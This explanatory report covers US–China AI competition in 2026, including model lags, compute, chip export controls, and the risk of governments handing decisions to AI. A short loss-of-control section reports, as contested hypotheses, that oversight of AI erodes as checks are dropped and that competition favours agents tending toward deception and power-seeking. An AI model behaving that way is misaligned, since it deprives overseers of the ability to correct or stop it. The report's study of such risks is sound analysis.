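# AI competition between the United States and China under Trump and Xi, and whether it could hand decisions to machines

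## What is an automated decision race?

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and to use it in their economies, armed forces and governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's proclamation "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in its account of how the idea of a race took hold in the United States. Trump and Xi Jinping have also made AI a subject of their 2026 summits. Most writing about the competition focuses on which country has the better technology. A separate worry is that, to keep up with each other, the two governments might let machines make decisions that people make now.

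In an automated decision race, two rivals each hand more decisions to AI because the other is doing so and slower human decisions look like a weakness. A government that automates its tax office to save money is not in such a race, nor is one that fears its rival's speed but has so far kept its officials in charge.

Finance has gone through something similar on a small scale. In an essay on the website of CNAS (2018), a Washington security think tank, the defence analyst Paul Scharre compared future battlefields with stock markets, where algorithms trade so fast that microseconds matter. A trading firm that made a person approve every order would lose money to firms that did not. Speed alone gave firms a reason to use algorithms, even if they did not believe that an algorithm had better judgement than a trader.

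In an ordinary technology race, each side tries to build something first. The standard example is the Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik 1 in 1957. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that American politicians made the same comparison in January 2025, when the Chinese startup DeepSeek released its model R1. The competitors in such a race spend money, materials and talent, but their leaders can still take as long as before to decide what to do with the technology. In a decision race, each side also gives up deliberation, because the other side may no longer be taking time for a legal review or a night's sleep before answering. A decision race also has no finish line, because however fast one government becomes, the other can cut another step.

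Either kind of race can happen without the other. Countries with identical AI could still compete over how much each lets it do unchecked, and a country with worse AI might try to make up the difference by checking less. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Scharre opened *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) by stating that no AI arms race exists, but warned that military competition in AI could still lead people to lose control over warfare. He has kept to that view. In a summary of a later interview with him, Luisa Rodriguez of the podcast 80,000 Hours reports that he prefers the term "adoption competition" for the United States and China, and that AI takes up roughly 1% of the American defence budget. That figure is a fair objection to talk of an arms race, but a poor guide to whether there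 is a decision race, since removing an approval step costs almost nothing.

The closest earlier statement of the idea is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which argues that countries relying on humans for defence, economic development or regulation might fall behind states willing to give more power to AI. The paper also lists reasons to use AI that have nothing to do with a rival: AI administrators work around the clock, probably cost less in the long run and, if the state can control them, do not form power bases of their own. A ministry will usually have several of these reasons at once, so a decision race is hard to tell from ordinary automation while it is happening, and officials themselves may not know which one they are in.

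An automated decision race can start even if the rival is not actually faster. Liu and Widder compared how officials and internet users in both countries talked about DeepSeek. They found a circular process in which claims about an AI race justify spending and restrictions, which then serve as proof of the race. A mistaken belief that the other government has automated a decision could start the same process.

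### Frontier models and compute

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and it can fall well behind within a year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading American ones. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which released its Kimi K3 in July 2026. Many of these models now also work as agents, which carry out a chain of steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing what fails. Earlier chatbots only answered questions, so people could delegate much less to them.

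Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. It matters because developers using deep learning, the dominant method, have been able to turn more data and computing power into steadily better performance, according to Rendall and colleagues. Compute is also physical, so governments can interfere with it. US export controls limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines abroad, so the American company Nvidia built the H800, a chip with reduced specifications, to sell in China. DeepSeek trained its model R1 on H800s. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecast in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power would become "the world's most critical strategic asset".

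### Research, war and advice

A decision race could take hold in AI research, in military operations and crises, and in the advice that reaches leaders.

AI researchers must choose which idea to test, how much compute to spend on it, which results to trust and when a model is good enough to release. In automated AI research, AI systems design, test and improve AI systems. Rendall and colleagues see early stages of this in the crucial role that AI coding agents already have in AI engineering. They cite PostTrainBench, which Ben Rank and colleagues built to test whether agents can handle post-training, the later stage of development in which researchers take a model that has learned from raw data and train it further for particular uses. A laboratory that gives this stage to an agent lets it make many small decisions about data and method, while people still set the goal. The larger step would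 be to let the machines choose what to build next. Competition gives laboratories a reason to take that step, because a laboratory that waits for its researchers to read results leaves its chips idle while a competitor's keep running.

Research has a feedback loop that the other two areas lack. AI that helps with research may lead to AI that is better at research, and some researchers expect this cycle to become an "intelligence explosion". Rendall and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and cite its critics, some of whom stress that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything.

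Military organisations feel the pressure of time more directly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, cites reports by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence of drones that can complete a mission without a connection to their operator. The ministry names faster decisions and lower risk to its personnel as objectives. Jamming is another driver. Each army uses radio interference to cut the link between the other's drones and their pilots, and a drone that needs its pilot then fails. The paper cautions that a drone that steers itself over the last stretch to a target is different from one that selects the target. The Ukrainian case is therefore good evidence of time pressure, but weaker evidence that commanders have given up the decision to kill.

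In a crisis between large powers, handing decisions to machines could look less dramatic. Software might recommend moves faster than staff can review them, and the staff might approve them anyway. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the motive is that failing to adopt superior AI may look irresponsible to people in charge of national security.

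Advice to leaders is the hardest of the three to observe, because the leader still signs the order. AI can draft the options, forecasts and negotiating positions put before a president, and so influence his decision even if he chooses freely among them. The best-known example so far is much more casual. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), a story by the news agency AFP carried in The Korea Times, cites reports that Trump used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, at a meeting with Musk in December 2025. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to InternetUA's *Трамп може радитись з ШІ щодо важливих політичних рішень* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of American press reports, Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was an unpopular dictator and that Venezuelans might greet his capture with joy. Trump ordered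 the operation to capture Maduro a few weeks later.

No evidence shows that the chatbot determined it, and nothing in these reports suggests that Trump turned to Grok because he thought Xi had a faster adviser. AI advice reached a president on a question of war, but without the competitive motive that would make the episode part of a race. The episode did alarm the opposition, and in October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, asked the White House to preserve its exchanges with chatbots. They also requested a closed-door briefing on matters such as vendor contracts and cybersecurity safeguards, as Wilkinson reported in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026). The White House replied that it keeps the records it is required to keep.

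The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may amplify a leader's biases and repeat his assumptions back to him "with the authority of objective analysis". This risk fits the reported exchange well. A human adviser can do the same, but takes longer and usually does so with other people in the room.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A decision race does not have to lead to loss of control. A government that regrets delegating decisions to a system can take them back, as long as the system still responds to correction and somebody still knows how to do the work.

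Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how both provisos could gradually lapse without anyone deciding to drop them. At first, human overseers check the AI's output carefully. After they find nothing to correct for months or years, the organisation removes the checks for efficiency. Meanwhile, companies and governments adopt whichever agents are most effective against their rivals. Hendrycks expects those agents to tend towards deception and power-seeking, a much more contestable claim than the one about the checks.

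Conflict may speed this up. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that military pressure makes leaders more willing to give AI systems risky "affordances" (permissions and capabilities), and that people then become less able to intervene. The paper is about smaller wars, and the case for this mechanism is strongest in fragile states with long conflicts, so it may apply only partly to the United States and China. The paper also describes how the opposite could happen. Rules that keep a person in the decision could preserve the power to override a misbehaving system, and AI might strengthen institutions by improving their records or reducing corruption. Rendall and colleagues likewise acknowledge that AI could reason with less of the emotion and misperception that distort human choices in a crisis, so the case against delegation cannot simply assume that people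 decide well.

Rendall and colleagues think the gravest form of loss of control involves superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The word has become ambiguous. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an executive order in September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and his administration now speaks of "super intelligence". An American official who uses the phrase may be referring only to a chatbot.

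### Who decides in Washington and Beijing

Trump commands the armed forces and sets AI policy, while the officials under him compete. In October 2026 he created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes officials as divided over oversight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, had encouraged some, while Michael and the investor David Sacks were wary of anything that might slow development. Kupor, a co-chair of the task force, played down the differences, saying "we need to win".

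Stephen Miller replaced Wiles as chief of staff on 9 November, according to Whisnant's *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* (2026). This matters more than most staff changes because Wiles had spent eight months coordinating the agencies that deal with AI. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the White House.

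Private companies make most of the technical decisions. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* notes that the vast majority of AI breakthroughs come from industry, whereas nuclear weapons came out of government programmes. An American laboratory chooses how much of its research to hand to agents. The Commerce Department reviews leading models before release only if the developer volunteers, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all done so, according to Curi. The same department houses the government's AI safety centre, whose staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the administration. On 3 December the two sides set deadlines for four of its goals, one of which is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the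 month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). American laboratories are in both of the "barely controlled" races that the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described in June, before the accord, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers.

In China, formal authority is concentrated in Xi, who is general secretary of the Communist Party, state president and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He also leads the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership. A Party commission on science and technology sets the broad direction of research, which ministries then plan and fund. The National Development and Reform Commission handles large investments, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the AI industry. The Cyberspace Administration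 regulates what the public can use, and since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering most chatbots to the public.

China's AI models still come largely from companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Their engineers face the same daily choices as engineers in California about what to leave to an AI agent. The Party can overrule a Chinese company far more easily than Trump can overrule an American one, but it first has to know what is happening inside the laboratory. Much of the delegation would happen in settings and workflows that no minister sees.

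Neither leader has said he wants to hand his decisions to machines. Could each government's fear of being slower than the other still lead both to hand over decisions that neither would give up if it had no rival?

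## How close are the two countries, and do they want the same thing?

A government's fear of being slower than its rival depends partly on how close it thinks the rival is. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are a few months behind the best American ones on most tests. The United States has several times as much computing power, though China is adding electricity much faster. The two governments' official plans describe rather different aims, and some analysts doubt that there is a single race.

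### How far apart are the models?

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download, run and change the model, while customers can use a closed model only through its developer. The best American models are closed and most of the leading Chinese ones are open, so the comparison is a fair stand-in for the national one, as long as no Chinese company is keeping a much better model to itself.

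*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index of benchmark results. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed closed models by 177 days. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

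The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, but it then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out. Officials can therefore cite an accurate figure whether they want to raise the alarm or boast of a comfortable lead. Averages are steadier, and the research group Epoch AI found on its own index that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

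Chinese models are further behind in cybersecurity. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that a newer Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. The two studies used different tests, so the higher October figure is weak evidence that the gap widened over the summer.

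A model that is half a year behind can still do a lot of damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 compromised six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Without human input, the model worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. For some purposes, a government may care less about who is ahead than about whether its rival's models have passed a threshold like this one.

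Public tests may also make the trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the training data by accident. If newer models show the same pattern, the estimate of three months is too short.

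Old tests can also mislead. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared open and closed models across several years by rescaling each period's test results so that the best counted as 100. DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The two models did perform about equally on these tests, but OpenAI had by then already released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

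All these figures compare released models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American laboratory finishes a model three months before releasing it, and a Chinese one releases its model immediately, a public lag of three months means a real lag of six. Washington knows something about unreleased American models, while Beijing presumably has to guess. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the government was consulting Google and OpenAI about their release schedules, and that he expected a big jump from both. Unreleased models matter most where laboratories use their own AI to build the next one.

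Chinese laboratories may also be close partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large distillation campaigns by Chinese laboratories. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that distillation explains only part of the progress. Chan's reasons were that it can improve a model only so far and that Chinese researchers publish real innovations that American researchers recognise. A laboratory that depended on distillation could follow the leaders closely but would struggle to overtake them, so the size of the lag is an incomplete guide to what would happen if the leaders stopped.

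### Chips, electricity and money

The difference in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

The ratio depends on how chips are counted. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which covers the chips companies own anywhere in the world, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than that of any one of the top American cloud companies. It leaves out smuggled chips, which could be a large omission. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by then, about a third of China's total compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The H100 is a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit.) Staff at the Federal Reserve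 (2026), the American central bank, treat their own Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, therefore compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It projects an American advantage in 2030 of between threefold and seventeenfold, depending on what Washington does about smuggling, rentals and export licences, and on how many chips China can make.

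For now, China makes few AI chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against about 6 million from Nvidia. Each Huawei chip has roughly a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's chips together would provide about a twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by wiring thousands of weaker chips into one system, but the chips in such a large system are too far apart to all exchange data at full speed.

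*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of a single site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a wide margin of error (36,000 to 141,000). Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that estimated how much electricity the computers inside could use. They then used sales records to infer which chips Huawei had probably installed. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's computing power.

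The United States has seven times as much compute as China, but Chinese models are only a few months behind, partly because a laboratory can concentrate its compute on one good model. It then runs short when customers arrive. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights eases the shortage by letting other companies run the model on their own machines. Chinese chips are also becoming good enough for training. According to Fortune (2026), the food-delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese processors, and the model performed about as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases from February.

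Compute will matter more as governments and companies hand work to agents. A chatbot uses processing power only while someone is waiting for an answer, but an agent may run for hours, and an organisation may want thousands of them. The country with less compute could copy the best model and still run far fewer instances of it.

China's advantage is in electricity. Chan reports that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind, and that in four years it has built as much new capacity as the whole American grid has. Solar panels and wind turbines produce well below their maximum on average, so the comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage. American data centres may need 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, roughly 9% of the country's electricity demand, and American AI companies increasingly warn of shortages. Electricity cannot make up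 for missing chips in the short run, but it could help China use weaker chips that need more power for the same work, if China can produce enough of them.

American companies are also spending far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years. Fudan University cites Stanford's AI Index for a 23-fold difference in private AI investment. Private investment is an unfair measure of China, where the state pays for so much, and Chan mentions a new $138 billion national venture fund that has robotics among its key targets. But state money is unlikely to close the gap. A report by Hart (2026) on the trade site Auton AI News, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, puts China's planned investment in computing capacity at $532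 billion over five years. If that is right, it is less than the four American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

### Who uses Chinese and American AI?

American companies are well ahead in revenue. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Z.ai took in $106 million in 2025, according to Fortune, although investors at times valued it at more than $127 billion.

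China does better on measures of use. Developers have downloaded more Chinese than American models from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Evli (2026), a Finnish investment firm, cites a Bloomberg report that the share of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between many companies' models, rose from around 20% to 48% in the year to June 2026. But OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than most, and companies with a direct contract with OpenAI or Anthropic don't need it. Downloaded models may also never be used. Still, Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, so at least some of the demand comes from large American businesses.

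A free model can be popular without earning enough to fund the next one. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an essay in a newsletter on AI research, argues that the long-term gap depends more on economics than on ability, and that closed laboratories may pull ahead where they can train directly on user feedback. On that view, revenue is one of the better predictors of who will be ahead in a few years, and it favours the Americans.

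China looks stronger outside the data centre. The robot maker Unitree says it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Chan, and Chinese carmakers are trying some out on assembly lines. ByteDance and ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant operates other apps for its owner, though Brookings notes that such phones have had trouble getting access to WeChat, which much of daily life in China depends on. Waymo and Tesla still lead in self-driving cars, but China has more companies trying to make most of these products.

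### What the governments say they want

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. Its three parts cover innovation, data centres and their power supply, and diplomacy, which includes exporting American AI to allies. The plan's declared aim is global technological dominance, and it does not define winning as building any particular kind of machine. It calls for fewer regulations and, as Chan notes with approval, more American open-weight models.

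The part of the plan most relevant to a decision race is about the Pentagon. The plan tells the department to list workflows that AI could take over and, once automating one succeeds, to make the change permanent as quickly as practicable. That would make the change harder to reverse, but many of the workflows will be things like logistics and paperwork, where a mistake costs money rather than starting a war.

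In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data and supercomputers in one platform, where AI agents can test hypotheses and automate research. Genesis is meant to advance science in general, from energy to medicine, not to build a superintelligence. In December 2025 Trump signed an order targeting state AI laws, again in the name of American dominance.

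Bessent has been plainer about the competition than most of the documents. Fudan University quotes him as calling it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China. He added that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because it was ahead. He also wants to put "U.S. values" into AI practices and spread them worldwide.

China's main AI plan, "AI Plus", aims to get the technology widely used. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025, with a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. It builds on a 2017 plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chan says Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve everything else, and that their goal is not artificial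 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He adds that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defence.

At least one Chinese statement complicates that reading. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators render the phrase both as "artificial general intelligence" and as "general-purpose AI", which would support opposite conclusions about whether China is pursuing AGI. A single phrase is weak evidence either way, and China's funding and targets since then have mostly been for AI adoption.

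China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 prioritizes "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. According to Chan, it also calls for "extraordinary measures", mainly in semiconductors, to overcome American export controls.

China presents itself abroad as a partner for countries that neither power has courted much. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, three days after Trump's Action Plan. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Here the two governments are competing for the same thing, because American companies lose a customer when a ministry builds its services on Chinese models and cloud computing.

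The two countries' plans overlap most in promoting AI adoption, including by the state. Either government could put AI agents into its ministries without believing in superintelligence. Their stated reasons are mostly productivity and better services, which points to ordinary automation rather than a decision race.

### One race or several?

Brookings argues that Chinese companies are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, while Americans are obsessed with AGI. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the two countries to a sprinter and a marathon runner. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a World Economic Forum panel in June that China's advantage was never in building the largest model. According to Asia Times, he thinks it lies in having more factories and more cost-conscious owners, and that most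 of the profit will go to the firms that install the systems.

In the efficiency race, engineers look for ways to do the same work with fewer or weaker chips. A "mixture of experts" model activates only some of its parts for each piece of text. Quantisation stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory; Alibaba's techniques can halve the memory a model needs. American laboratories use such methods too, but Chan says they are much more central in China, largely out of necessity.

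Adoption and physical integration may reinforce each other. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how cheap open models spread through factories, logistics networks and robots, which then produce real-world data. The paper describes the two countries as locked in a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades, and argues that China could win in ways that a comparison of chatbots would miss.

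Efficiency is the weakest part of the argument that the two countries are running separate races. A laboratory that gets twice as much out of each chip can halve its costs or train a stronger model on the chips it has. Chinese laboratories' interest in efficiency is therefore what one would expect if they were racing for AGI with too few chips. Adoption is better evidence of different priorities, because the state has written targets for it and factory robots can provide most of their benefits without a breakthrough in general intelligence.

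Some critics object to the story that the two countries are racing, whatever the companies are doing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge called it "the most dangerous fiction" in a 2025 paper. He argued that there is little evidence that China is rushing to build superintelligence, and that talk of a race could start one. Scharre objected more narrowly to the label "arms race". Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) criticizes the race frame for obscuring differences between the two countries' goals.

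Liu and Widder show how easily people fit new facts into the story. They tracked reactions to the H800 chips behind DeepSeek's R1. American officials treated the chips as a leak in the export controls and a reason to tighten them, while Chinese state media presented them as proof that the blockade had failed. Chinese engineers on the discussion site Zhihu cheered but pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software, and Americans on Reddit talked about Nvidia's share price. R1 also seemed to need far less compute than its American rivals, which could have been an argument for building fewer data centres, but American officials concluded that the country needed to build them faster.

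This is good evidence that officials in both capitals interpret events to suit a policy they already favour. It is weaker evidence about what the laboratories are trying to build, and on that question the companies' stated positions count against the critics. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would only be the beginning and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. OpenAI has had AGI as its mission since its early years. According to Rhodium Group's summary, Anthropic argues that the United States has limited time to use its compute lead before AI can build its own successors.

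Brookings treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI. They matter because their companies make some of the most capable and widely used models in China, and a race needs only a few competitors near the front. However, the published Chinese plans do not commit Xi's government to reaching superintelligence first. Chinese companies, as well as American ones, are therefore trying to build superintelligence, but the evidence does not establish that both governments are racing to reach it.

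Growth in China's chip supply may show how much of its restraint is a choice. If Chinese laboratories are concentrating on cheap, useful models because they lack the chips to train enormous ones, they should change course as Huawei's output grows. If they prefer deployment, they will use the new chips to serve factories, phones and offices. Somala and Bye estimate that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. According to Hart, DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, which would be enough to try training one.

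## How does each side try to hold the other back?

Since 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's supply of the chips needed to train and run frontier models. China has responded by restricting exports of minerals that American industry depends on and by building its own chips. American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation.

### What do the chip controls restrict?

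According to *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the first controls covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau wanted to stop China from buying or producing such chips. Exporters need a licence for anything the controls cover. For the best chips, officials apply a "presumption of denial" to China, which means they refuse unless they see a good reason not to.

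The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually perform about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is roughly the same for both. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 and its newer B200 about 36,000. Since October 2023, data-centre chips have needed an export licence if their TPP is 4,800 or more, and small, dense chips have needed one at a lower TPP.

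A limit based on a single number can be evaded. The 2022 rule covered only powerful chips that also had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the result as the H800. After the Bureau closed that gap in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP well below the limit but very fast memory. Fast memory matters more for running a finished model than for training one, so the H20 was useful for running agents.

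The United States can restrict chip production because a few companies control the hardest steps. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Washington also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended that claim to more chipmaking equipment. Some senators want to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

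### From the H20 to the H200

Joe Biden's administration kept tightening the controls. In its last days, in January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Trump's officials said in May that they would not enforce it.

The Trump administration reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip within months. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which in practice stopped sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government got 25%.

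The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this decision into law in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which combines the H100's processor with more and faster memory, is under both limits, but the B200 is not. Exporters must certify that the sale will not make any American customer wait for chips. They can send China at most half as many as they ship to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment.

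A Chinese company could now apply for H200 chips for use in Shanghai with some hope of approval, but an application for its own data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese laboratories could avoid the licence system by renting chips abroad. A Malaysian company, for example, could buy Nvidia chips and sell computing time to a laboratory in Beijing without any chip entering China. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), an article on the German AI website KIberblick, cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3.

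On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, the Bureau released a rule against this practice. It took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s, or roughly a hundredth of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies enough rented compute for small projects but not for training a frontier model.

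Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked data centres. Those that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts customers headquartered in the United States.

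Enforcing US chip export controls depends heavily on what suppliers know about their customers' customers and how quickly officials act. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the criminal inquiry was still open in November 2026. ABC News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for restricting sales to Megaspeed too late. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

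Smuggling on the scale that Epoch AI estimates would be hard to stop even if officials worked faster. Even the low end of the estimate is more than three times the computing power of Horinger. The new rule does little about chips already in China, but it seems to be affecting the rental market. Data centres in Asia are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

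### Rare earths and Chinese chips

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of metals that go into magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals. In October it announced much wider controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. These closely resembled existing American controls on foreign goods made with American technology.

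The October announcement came less than two weeks after Washington extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce in which each side suspended its new measure for a year. The American suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). China had therefore forced the United States to shelve a control within weeks, which protests had not achieved before.

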